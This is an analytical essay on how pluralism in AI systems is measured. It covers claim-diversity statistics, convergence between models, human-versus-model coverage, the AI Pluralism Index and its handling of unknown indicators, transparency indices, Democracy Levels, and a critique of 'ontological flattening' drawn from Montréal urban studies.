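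Two papers help explain why pluralism should be measured across all the answers AI systems give, as well as in each answer. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, draw on a philosophical tradition that values diverse communities because their members notice one another's blind spots. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, warn of knowledge collapse, in which people learn about the world mainly through language models and encounter an ever narrower set of ideas.

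### Counting distinct claims

Wright and colleagues measure variety by counting what a model claims about a topic. Their method has three steps before any calculation:

1. Ask the model about the topic in 200 ways, for example by requesting an essay.
2. Use a language model to split the responses into separate claims.
3. Group claims that mean the same thing, which requires each claim to imply the other.

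Other methods group texts by similarity, which can put opposite claims in the same group. For example, the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the statement that he is not.

The researchers then calculate Hill–Shannon diversity, a statistic that ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

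Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, and D is the effective number of claims. If a model makes K distinct claims equally often, D equals K. D falls as some claims become more common than others. The table shows two hypothetical systems that make the same four claims about car-free streets.

| Claim | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Streets become quieter | 25% | 85% |
| Cafés gain customers | 25% | 5% |
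| Traffic moves to the next road | 25% | 5% |
| Some residents find it harder to reach a doctor | 25% | 5% |
| Distinct claims | 4 | 4 |
| Hill–Shannon diversity | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The systems would score the same on a simple count. But System B mostly repeats the point about noise, so its Hill–Shannon diversity is only 1.8, the same as for a system that makes 1.8 claims equally often.

Because samples can miss rare claims, samples of equal size understate the difference in variety between models. A hundred claims may include everything a repetitive model would say but only a small part of what a varied one would. The number of claims that appear only once gives an estimate of how much is missing. If 20 of the 100 claims appear once, roughly one further claim in five would be new. Wright and colleagues use a refined version of this estimate to trim the models' samples to the same level of completeness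 before comparing them.

### Rising variety, but less than a web search

The study covers 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between November 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics consist of 30 general ones, such as free speech, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million responses, which contained 70 million claims.

Diversity generally rose over those three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But every model was less varied than the first 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5 had the highest average among the models, 2,621, and the web pages averaged 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete. Few people read 40 pages on a topic, so the comparison is about what the public as a whole might find rather than what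 one reader learns.

Giving models web pages to draw on raised their average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600. Large models scored about 190 points lower than medium-sized ones, and small models about 220 points higher. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so give more predictable answers. Another possible explanation is that small models may invent more claims. The method does not check whether claims are true, so an invented date counts as a new claim. Until someone repeats the analysis without the false claims, the result is weak evidence that larger models narrow what people can learn.

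A higher total also does not show whose knowledge the claims reflect. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims about national topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, so the finding describes what an English-speaking user would learn about those countries. Access to web pages did not correct the imbalance, because it helped much more with topics from some countries, including the United States, than with others. The researchers think this is because they ran their searches from the US.

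### Similarity between different developers' models

These scores measure how much one model varies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that different companies' models also give similar answers. They gave 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of them in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of answers.

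The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". A single model's repeated answers to the same request were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When 25 people judged the same pair of answers, they often disagreed about which was better, so the models were not converging on answers that everyone prefers.

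The raw similarity scores overstate how much models' answers converge, but the convergence is real. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared those scores only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

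The metaphors about time also come from the best-known example in the original study, which reported two main clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. Their effective number of metaphors, which uses the same formula as Hill–Shannon diversity, was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they left out answers that listed several metaphors. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the models did concentrate heavily on one idea. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it made the models' answers look more alike than most topics would.

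Embeddings can miss variety as well as exaggerate similarity. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity measure to their own models' responses, most of the rise in diversity over time disappeared, and so did the effects of model size and web pages. A finding that diversity is rising or stagnant therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator counts claims or compares embeddings.

### Models compared with human writers

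People have called time a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be reflecting human habits faithfully. Nobody can tell without knowing how varied people's answers to the same request are. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* supplies such a comparison for three other tasks, which are thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The study uses embeddings to calculate two figures:

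Reach = (human responses close to at least one model response) / (all human responses)

In-boundary rate = (model responses close to at least one human response) / (all model responses)

These resemble coverage and validity but compare individual pieces of writing instead of views. In the paper's example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model comes close to three of the four human responses, and two of its three responses are close to a human one.

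The researchers tested five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They then measured how well a second group of human responses, equal in number to the model's, covered the first.

| Source of responses | Reach: rope / words / fan fiction | In-boundary rate: rope / words / fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
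| Models, low temperature | 20.8% / 22.0% / 39.9% | 97.1% / 98.5% / 97.3% |
| Models, high temperature | 49.5% / 55.2% / 53.4% | 91.7% / 96.9% / 95.9% |
| People | 88.9% / 89.4% / 88.5% | 90.0% / 93.0% / 89.9% |

Even at the higher temperature, the models' answers covered little more than half of what people wrote. They covered unusual responses least, and pooling several models' answers added little. In the fan fiction, the models mostly covered passages with familiar characters and places. They more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with sentence fragments.

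The fan fiction result needs some caution because the models all received the same short instruction, whereas the human writers chose their own subjects and wrote for a community of fans. A model that isn't given an idea to start from may fall back on the obvious one. The other two tasks have less of this problem, and the gap there was about as large. But all five models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading models.

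### Which topics models stress

Knowing which answers disappear is more informative than knowing only that variety has fallen. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) lists what disappears from models' answers about solutions to climate change. The researchers asked eight families of open models for the best or most promising solution, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They ran the same test before and after post-training, the later stage of training that usually includes human feedback.

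Models mentioned renewable energy much more often after post-training. The odds of a mention in the large post-trained models were about 45 times those in the smaller original models. The paper describes this as 45 times more likely, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. With that ratio, a topic that appeared in 10% of answers would rise to about 83%. Social and political approaches, proposals for alternative economic systems, and nuclear power all became rarer. However, low-cost versions of leading commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often, so the models do not all lean the same way on every topic.

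Peter and colleagues see a preference for technical fixes over social change. The results of their second test, on poverty and homelessness, fit that description less well. Post-training made models more likely to mention retraining workers, but also universal basic income, which is a large political change. It made them less likely to mention reforms of renting and pensions.

Some of the narrowing may come from the prompts, which asked for a one-sentence answer, with room for only one or two solutions. Lake and colleagues' results suggest that a longer answer might include the missing ones. Telling the leading models to brainstorm diverse solutions first brought back some of the neglected topics but made clean transport rarer in their answers. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closest to the original models' range.

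### When variety is not pluralism

A model's answers can become more varied without representing more people's values. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the range of valid answers a model gives from its representation of groups, and show that one can exist without the other. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have at least 200. Students miss out on the other proofs, but no group's values are left out. Conversely, a chatbot could make twenty different points about car-free streets equally often, all in favour of broad expansion. Its Hill–Shannon diversity would be 20, whereas a chatbot that made one point for each of the three positions would score 3.

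Maximising diversity can also make a model less representative of the people it serves. The residents' 50/30/20 split has a diversity of 2.8. A model that argued for each position a third of the time would score 3.0 but would misrepresent how many people hold each view. If 98% of residents want broken street lights repaired and 2% don't, the diversity of opinion is only 1.1, so nearly identical answers reflect real agreement. Peter and colleagues accept that diversity should not be a goal in itself, since some of what post-training removes is toxic.

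Variety also does not show that anyone holds the views in question. Raising the temperature widened the range of the models' responses, but more of them then fell outside the range of the human sample. Those responses were not necessarily worthless, because people's own responses fell outside it even more often. Variety can be superficial too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors differ much more in their embeddings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

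A human sample of equal size helps with most of these problems, because it shows how much variety to expect and what the models leave out. Such samples are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked paid participants to answer three prompts, then discarded the results because they suspected that most had come from language models. Wright and colleagues warn that model-written text could come to dominate search results, which makes the web a doubtful baseline too. A model might then match the variety of the web only because the web had become less varied. Text written before chatbots existed avoids this problem, but it cannot show how people disagree about later events.

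## Who has a say in how AI is developed

The company that runs a model can change its answers overnight, however varied or balanced they are. Suppose the city's chatbot always sets out all three positions on car-free streets. A few employees could rewrite its instructions this evening, and tomorrow it would argue only for broad expansion. Residents would have had no say in either version, and the chatbot would give weight to their values only as long as a handful of people wanted it to. On this view, pluralism depends on whether the people affected by AI can influence its goals, data, safeguards and deployment.

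*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for putting some decisions about AI under democratic control. It cites the usual justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, prevents some people from dominating others, and can produce better decisions than a few people would reach alone. The point about domination applies most directly to chatbots, because a company that treats all its users well still has unchecked power over them if nothing obliges it to continue.

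Many of a developer's decisions also can't be seen in a chatbot's answers. A test of the city's chatbot would not show whether the developer had trained it on residents' messages, or whether a resident harmed by a wrong answer could appeal to anyone. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, adds that differences in how developers govern the leading systems matter more when those systems give broadly similar answers. The convergence between models described earlier strengthens this argument, because a resident who can't get a different answer by switching chatbots needs some other way to change it.

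But giving people a say in how a model is developed doesn't guarantee that its answers will be pluralistic. The half of the city's residents who want broad expansion could vote for a chatbot that argues only for that. A well-organised group of drivers or cyclists could also dominate a consultation that few other people hear about. Measuring who has influence therefore can't replace testing what a model writes.

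### What earns credit in the AI Pluralism Index

The AI Pluralism Index (AIPI), which Mushkani designed, scores developers instead of answers. A developer can be a company, a research group or a public body. The index has four pillars, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Participatory governance:** whether people outside the organisation can give input that reaches its decisions.
- **Inclusivity and diversity:** who works on the system, which languages it supports, how accessible it is, and how well it works for different groups.
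- **Transparency:** what the developer publishes about a system's purpose, data, limitations and changes.
- **Accountability:** how the developer handles incidents, audits, security flaws and appeals.

A practice earns credit only if it leaves a public record that outsiders can check. For full credit, a document must identify who decides, describe the process and record the outcome. It also needs a date and a permanent web address, and anything behind a paywall or login is ineligible. Statements of principle earn nothing unless a mechanism backs them up. An advisory board earns nothing if the developer doesn't publish its remit, members, schedule and results.

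Suppose a developer asks residents how the chatbot should handle questions about local politics. The developer would earn no credit for an online feedback form, but would earn some for publishing the residents' proposals with its decision on each one and its reasons. It doesn't have to accept any of the proposals, because a rejection with reasons also completes the process.

These rules make the scores easy to audit, since anyone can look up the documents and dispute a score. But they also mean the index misses whatever a developer does in private, and a developer could publish the right documents without changing its practice.

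### From documents to a score

Coders use the evidence to score each indicator from 0 to 1. Yes-or-no indicators get either 1 or 0. Others get 1 for a well-documented practice that outsiders can verify, 0.5 for partial evidence and 0 for none. One indicator covers red teaming by outsiders, who try to make a system misbehave. A developer scores 0 if it involves no outsiders, 0.5 if it holds occasional events or draws participants from only one region, and 1 if it holds regular exercises in several regions and shows what changed as a result.

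Some indicators count things, such as consultations or supported languages. A count c becomes a score through a logarithm:

s(c) = min(1, log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_ref))

Here c_ref is the 95th percentile of the counts in that release of the index, so only about one developer in twenty exceeds it. If c_ref is 15, a developer with one consultation scores 0.25, three consultations score 0.5, seven score 0.75, and fifteen or more score 1. The first few consultations raise the score most, which limits how much a developer can gain by holding dozens of trivial ones. Mushkani also restricts what counts. For example, a language counts only if the developer has translated at least three of the interface, the help pages, the policies and the appeals channel.

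Mushkani describes these scores as comparable across releases because c_ref is fixed for each version, but they are comparable only if later versions keep the same value. If other developers held more consultations and c_ref rose to 31 in the next version, the score of a developer that still held seven would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

The most important choice is how to treat indicators for which the coders found nothing either way. The AIPI calls these *unknown* and handles them in three ways. For a pillar with n indicators, let k be the number with evidence and T the sum of their scores:

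Evidence coverage = k / n

Known-only score = T / k

Lower bound = T / n

Upper bound = (T + n − k) / n

The known-only score leaves unknown indicators out, the lower bound counts each of them as 0, and the upper bound counts each as 1. (Evidence coverage has nothing to do with the coverage of views that OvertonBench measures.) The overall score under each treatment is the average of the four pillars:

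AIPI = ¼ × (participation + inclusivity + transparency + accountability)

A developer with several systems gets the average of those systems' scores. The table shows example scores for a hypothetical developer with one system and four indicators per pillar, where "?" means unknown. The developer's first participation score is based on three consultations, with c_ref set to 15.

| Pillar | Indicator scores | Evidence coverage | Lower bound | Known-only | Upper bound |
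|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0.5, ?, ?, ? | 25% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Inclusivity | 0.5, 0, ?, ? | 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Transparency | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accountability | 1, 0, ?, ? | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Overall | – | 56% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Participation and transparency both have a known-only score of 0.50, but the participation score depends on one indicator and the transparency score on four. Mushkani therefore recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lower bound, and that researchers comparing developers use the known-only score together with the full range.

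Another problem is that the index weights its pillars equally. It defines pluralism as the ability of affected people to shape AI, yet participation contributes only a quarter of the score. A developer that scored 0 on participation and 0.6 on the other pillars would get 0.45 overall. One that scored 0.9 on participation and 0.2 on the rest would get 0.38, although it gave people far more say. Mushkani advises buyers to set a minimum for each pillar, which would rule out the first developer, but a ranking by overall score would still place it above the second.

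### The pilot scores and their bounds

The pilot used evidence that Mushkani gathered between May and September 2025, so it doesn't include later documents such as Anthropic's 2026 constitution. OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with evidence for about 40% of the indicators. Anthropic came second with 0.20 and evidence for about 28%. Stability AI, Mistral AI and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17. Six organisations scored about 0.14, including Meta, Alibaba Cloud and the innovation office of the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The Vietnamese developer VinAI scored 0.12. The median organisation had evidence for only about 18% of the indicators.

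These figures are enough to estimate the bounds if each developer's evidence coverage was the same in every pillar. The lower bound is then the known-only score multiplied by the coverage, and the upper bound is the lower bound plus the share of unknown indicators. For OpenAI, the lower bound is 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 and the upper bound is 0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73.

| Developer | Known-only score | Evidence coverage | Estimated lower bound | Estimated upper bound |
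|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 40% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 28% | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Hypothetical developer with typical pilot results | 0.14 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.85 |

OpenAI leads on the known-only score and the lower bound, but Anthropic leads on the upper bound because more of its indicators are unknown. The pilot therefore does not establish which company gives people more say.

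This conclusion barely depends on the assumption of equal coverage. If the published coverage is close to the average across the four pillars, OpenAI's range is about 0.60 wide and Anthropic's about 0.72, however the evidence is spread. Two ranges of those widths can't both fit between 0 and 1 without overlapping. In general, two developers' ranges can avoid overlapping only if their evidence coverage adds up to more than 100%. No developer in the pilot exceeded about 40%, so the ranges cannot separate any two of them.

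Companies like to publicise good practices, so undocumented practices are probably weaker than documented ones, and the true scores may lie in the lower part of each range. But even modest differences between the two companies' undocumented practices could reverse their order. If OpenAI's unknown indicators averaged 0.10 and Anthropic's averaged 0.20, OpenAI would score 0.19 and Anthropic 0.20.

The scores are also hard to interpret for less conventional developers. BigScience, an open research collaboration, scored about the same as Meta. It may have given outsiders no more influence than a large company does, or it may have had fewer staff to write policies and reports. Mushkani acknowledges that the index risks favouring well-resourced developers and under-represents community projects, many of which are experimental or no longer active. It also favours developers whose documents are in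 English.

### The line between "no evidence" and "unknown"

More research could narrow these ranges, but only if coders agree on when to mark an indicator as unknown. The three-step rubric gives an indicator a 0 if there is no verifiable document, but a missing document is also the usual reason for marking an indicator as unknown. Scoring the indicator 0 results in a lower known-only score and higher evidence coverage than marking it as unknown.

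Suppose a pillar has ten indicators. The coders find documents that earn a developer 1 on one indicator, 0.5 on another, and nothing on the other eight.

| How coders record the eight gaps | Evidence coverage | Lower bound | Known-only | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 20% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| "No evidence" | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The known-only score for the same documents is 0.75 or 0.15, depending only on the label. The lower bound is the same under either label, which is another reason to prefer it.

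The pilot suggests that this problem arises in practice. Except on count-based indicators, any document that earns credit earns at least 0.5. A developer with a known-only score of 0.14 must therefore have scored 0 on roughly seven in ten of the indicators counted as known. Companies rarely state publicly that they have no appeals process, for example, so it is unclear how coders could have established so many absences. Some of these zeros may be gaps that another coder would have marked as unknown.

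The published figures may instead be lower bounds, although the paper labels them known-only. They rise almost in proportion to evidence coverage (0.14 at a typical 18%, 0.20 at 28% and 0.32 at 40%), as they would if unknown indicators counted as 0, which would also explain the low scores. The ranges would then be 0.32 to 0.92 for OpenAI and 0.20 to 0.92 for Anthropic, which still overlap. However, the pattern isn't proof of a mistake, because developers that document more may also do more.

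Mushkani's method requires two people to code a sample of indicators for each release, which would show how often coders treat the same gap differently. It also requires a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the ranking with different weights or without one of the pillars to measure how much the order changes. The version of the paper published in July 2026 describes both checks but gives no results for either. Until those results appear, an organisation that uses the index to choose a supplier should read the documents behind each score and give little weight to the ranking. Mushkani, who designed the index, also warns in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) that a benchmark can reduce contested meanings to a target that seems neutral.

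A clearer rule would be to score 0 only when a source shows that a practice is absent, or when a developer has had a fair chance to supply evidence and has none. Transparency needs different treatment because the pillar is meant to measure failures to disclose. If a developer has published no account of its training data, it makes little sense to call that unknown.

### Disclosure without influence

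The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, so it largely avoids the problem of unknowns. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. They also asked companies to report on their own practices, which gave each company a chance to fill gaps. For six companies that didn't submit a report, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves.

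The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them in 2025, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary of the results.

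People can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about, so disclosure is necessary for influence. One indicator covers how a company tells users that it trains models on data from its products. Others cover where the workers who produce training data live, how the company pays them and what protections they have. These workers are among the people most directly affected by AI development.

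But the index covers very little about whether those people can change anything. One indicator covers whether a developer discloses a way for users to submit feedback and a summary of what they submit, but not what the developer did in response. Another covers whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before a model's release, and a committee of the company's own employees would satisfy it. IBM's score therefore shows that outsiders can learn a great deal about the company's decisions, but it doesn't show that they can influence them.

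The two indexes also rank OpenAI and Anthropic differently. OpenAI is ahead in the AIPI pilot. In the transparency index, Anthropic meets every indicator that OpenAI meets, plus others, except for a reward programme for people who find flaws in AI systems and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic scored higher even though OpenAI submitted its own report, and companies that did so tended to score considerably higher.

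The two results are compatible because three-quarters of the AIPI concerns things other than transparency. However, Mushkani proposes comparing the AIPI's transparency pillar with outside measures of transparency to check its validity. If OpenAI also led on that pillar, the most likely explanations would be that the two projects define transparency differently or that one of them missed documents.

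### How much power a developer gives up

Neither index distinguishes consulting people from giving them power over decisions. In the AIPI, a developer can earn credit for a consultation even if it rejects every proposal. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework focuses on this difference. Its levels describe how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly of randomly selected citizens. The framework was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which also describe control passing in stages from one party to another.

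The table applies the levels to Ovadya and colleagues' example, rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the company, which decides when to consult and on what | People make recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | People write the rules, but the company can amend or veto them through a procedure set in advance |
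| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed remit |
| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and is binding | A planned new model triggers a new process |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | A system of checks and balances controls how the rules are made and updated |

At levels 1 and 2, the company makes the final decision, so the argument that a few people can change a chatbot overnight fully applies. A veto procedure set in advance at least makes such a change harder to hide. At level 3, the company can't simply overturn a decision it dislikes, but it still chooses whether to hold another process. At level 4, it also loses that choice.

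One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might give the public a provisional say over whether to release a model (level 2) and automatic, binding control over the rules for the model's behaviour (level 4). It can also limit a commitment, for example by making a decision binding for only two years. Giving the whole company a single level would hide these differences, much as the AIPI's overall score can hide a weak pillar.

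A higher level isn't always better. If the city's chatbot developer agreed to be bound by a vote of 200 people recruited at a motor show, the developer would reach level 3, but the voters would represent the city badly. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They also ask whether the company can carry out the decision and bind itself to it, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. These judgements are harder to check than whether a document exists, and the framework does not combine them into a score.

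The three instruments can disagree completely about the same developer, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Hypothetical developer | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AIPI participation pillar | Democracy Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its rules alone and publishes full details of its models | High | Low | 0 |
| Consults the public and publishes its reasons for rejecting every proposal | Depends on what else it discloses | Some credit | 1 |
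| Lets a citizens' panel set binding rules but publishes nothing | Low | Lower bound of 0 | 3 |

The third developer gives people the most power but scores worst on both indexes. The low scores are partly fair, because the public can't tell whether the developer obeyed the panel's decisions if it can't see them. Publishing the decisions is therefore part of what makes a binding commitment credible.

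Companies have little obvious reason to give up power voluntarily. Ovadya and colleagues argue that in several critical areas, giving it up would harm them less than the alternatives, such as belated compliance with regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. Their argument is plausible for disputes in which any choice will anger someone, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion. It is less convincing when the public might want to delay a profitable model, because the company would certainly lose revenue to avoid harms that might never happen.

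### Tracing public input to a model

Most leading AI companies have experimented with public input, according to Ovadya and colleagues, who list projects at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. They consider these efforts imperfect but useful for building experience. To show that public input influenced a model, a developer needs to publish who took part, what they proposed, what the developer did with each proposal, and what changed as a result in a model that people use.

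Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, from 2023, provides a partial record of how public input affected its models. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic used these principles, with duplicates removed and some slightly reworded, to train a research model. It later used one of them to train a model that it released to the public. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise informed development, which corresponds to level 1.

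Anthropic put an identifiable principle from a public consultation into a product, which is better evidence of public influence than a survey with no known consequence. But one principle is a small result, and including it does not prove that it changed the model's behaviour. To test that, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether they include the principle, and compare their answers. The participants were also all American, although the model's answers affect people elsewhere. The AIPI distinguishes consultation in a developer's home country from consultation in several regions, so this exercise would probably earn only partial credit for its reach.

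It is also possible that Anthropic would have adopted the principle anyway. If the public asks for something a company already intends to do, the two agree, but the public has had no influence. Suppose participants make 40 proposals, 30 of which match the company's existing rules, and the company adopts 2 of the other 10. The company could truthfully report that its rules now reflect 80% of the proposals (32 of 40). But it accepted only 20% of those that required a change (2 of 10), which is the better measure of influence.

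In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. Written rules make influence easier to trace, because outsiders can compare the text before and after a consultation and match each change to a proposal. High agreement between the public and the existing rules would suggest that participants find the rules acceptable, but it would not show that they influenced the rules. The changes OpenAI made where participants disagreed with it are better evidence of their influence, especially alongside the proposals it rejected and its reasons.

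Even when a company documents a change to its rules, someone has to test whether the model's answers changed too, because a model may not follow its written rules. The change also doesn't prove that the public had power, since the company may have accepted the proposal because it required no sacrifice. The most convincing evidence of public power would be a rule that participants chose and the company followed despite opposing it. An exercise at level 1 is unlikely to produce such evidence, because the company is free to drop whatever it opposes.

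## The case against scoring pluralism

Even when a public vote binds a developer, someone has to write the question. Suppose a city resident thinks the real issue is whether a street belongs to the people who live on it or to those passing through, and that cars are a minor part of it. None of the three positions on car-free streets expresses her view. A survey would leave her out or push her towards the nearest option, and a chatbot that set out all three positions would get full marks for coverage without mentioning her concern.

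Before anyone can calculate a score, they have to choose the questions, options and categories, and people may disagree about those choices. A larger sample or a better formula wouldn't help someone who objects to the options, because both take the options for granted.

### How a disputed idea becomes a category

Mushkani, who designed the AIPI, develops this objection in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*. He calls the problem *ontological flattening*. An ontology, in his sense, is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening happens when a system turns an idea that people understand in different ways into one fixed category and treats that category as neutral. He sets four conditions:

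1. People dispute the idea, or its meaning depends on place and history.
2. The system replaces it with a restricted category, a measurable stand-in or a rule for combining judgements.
3. The process erases disagreement and uncertainty, or treats them as noise.
4. The people affected have no real way to challenge or change the result.

The last two conditions distinguish flattening from the simplification that all software needs. Flattening also differs from bias, in which a system gives wrong or uneven answers within its categories. A system that flattens people may apply its categories consistently, even though those people never accepted them.

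Mushkani separates pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in the procedure that produced the system, as do Engelmann and Movva (2025) in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*. A model can offer many answers that all rest on categories nobody outside the developer could contest. Mushkani doesn't claim that existing methods fail.

### What happened to "inclusive" in Montréal

One of Mushkani's three urban cases is a project to measure how inclusive Montréal's streets are. Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 residents for *Street review* and drew four criteria from their answers: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve of the residents then rated photographs of 60 places from 1 to 4 on each criterion. The researchers averaged the ratings within six groups, such as elderly women and people with impaired mobility, and trained a model to predict these averages.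 They applied the model to about 45,000 street photographs and mapped the results across the city.

Residents meant many things by inclusion, few of which were easy to see in a photograph. Software labelled the parts of each image. The researchers kept nine categories, such as sidewalks, buildings, walls and vegetation, and discarded others, such as people, vehicles and bicycles.

| What participants raised | What the model had to work with |
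|---|---|
| Police, who reassured some people and made others feel excluded | No category for people |
| Fast cars and cyclists | No category for vehicles or bicycles |
| Cultural symbols and other signs of acceptance | Buildings and traffic signs, but the model struggled with symbols |
| Step-free routes and good kerbs | Sidewalks, but not details such as kerb quality |

Mushkani and Koseki also infer from correlations that the model ties inclusivity more closely to visual appeal than residents did. Inclusivity correlated at 0.55 with accessibility and 0.54 with aesthetics in the participants' ratings, and at 0.51 and 0.64 in the model's predictions. This is weak evidence that the meaning changed, because the predictions cover far more streets than the ratings, and with only 60 places the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.33 to 0.70. The discarded categories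 are better evidence.

The model's accuracy does not settle the matter either. It explained 89% of the variation in its test data, but Mushkani (2026) notes in his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, that the project had only 60 independent labelled places. A 15% test set therefore contains about nine. Even perfect predictions would only reproduce 12 people's opinions of photographs. In a separate exercise, 17 participants ranked seven photographs, and their agreement about which streets were inclusive was near zero or negative.

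Participants helped shape the criteria, discussed their ratings and responded to the model's outputs. It is less clear whether they could correct or withdraw the map, and Mushkani describes their long-term authority over its publication, revision and use as partial or unknown. Outlying neighbourhoods received lower scores, but they also had more of the dark, blurred and distorted photographs that made predictions unreliable, so a resident there would have good reason to contest a low score.

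The project clearly turned a disputed idea into a fixed category. But it kept separate scores for each group, so it may not have erased disagreement, and it is also unclear whether it left residents without recourse. By Mushkani's conditions, the project illustrates the risk of flattening but does not clearly show that flattening occurred.

His other cases show how a summary figure can hide uncertainty. In one, community organisations helped produce 634 concepts of good public space, which workshops reduced to six criteria. The researchers used majority votes on pairs of images to tune an image generator. Residents later compared the tuned model with the original, and preferred the tuned model in 700 judgements, preferred the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. The tuned model won 70% of the non-neutral judgements, but only 33% of all judgements.

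One study compared seven AI models' descriptions of 100 urban scenes with labels from 12 people. On some of the 30 dimensions, the people agreed with each other less than they would have by chance, so there was no reliable answer to score the models against.

### An audit without a total

Mushkani's alternative is Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, a qualitative audit with five headings.

| Heading | What the auditor asks | A sign of failure |
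|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can affected people contest the categories and measures? | Fixed labels with no stated reason or route of appeal |
| Epistemic inclusion | Which kinds of knowledge count as evidence? | Only experts frame the problem |
| Procedural authority | Do participants have power, or only a voice? | Consultation starts after the core decisions |
| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement, neutral answers and abstentions? | A single score hides them |
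| Lifecycle accountability | Who maintains these commitments after release? | Responsibility ends at publication |

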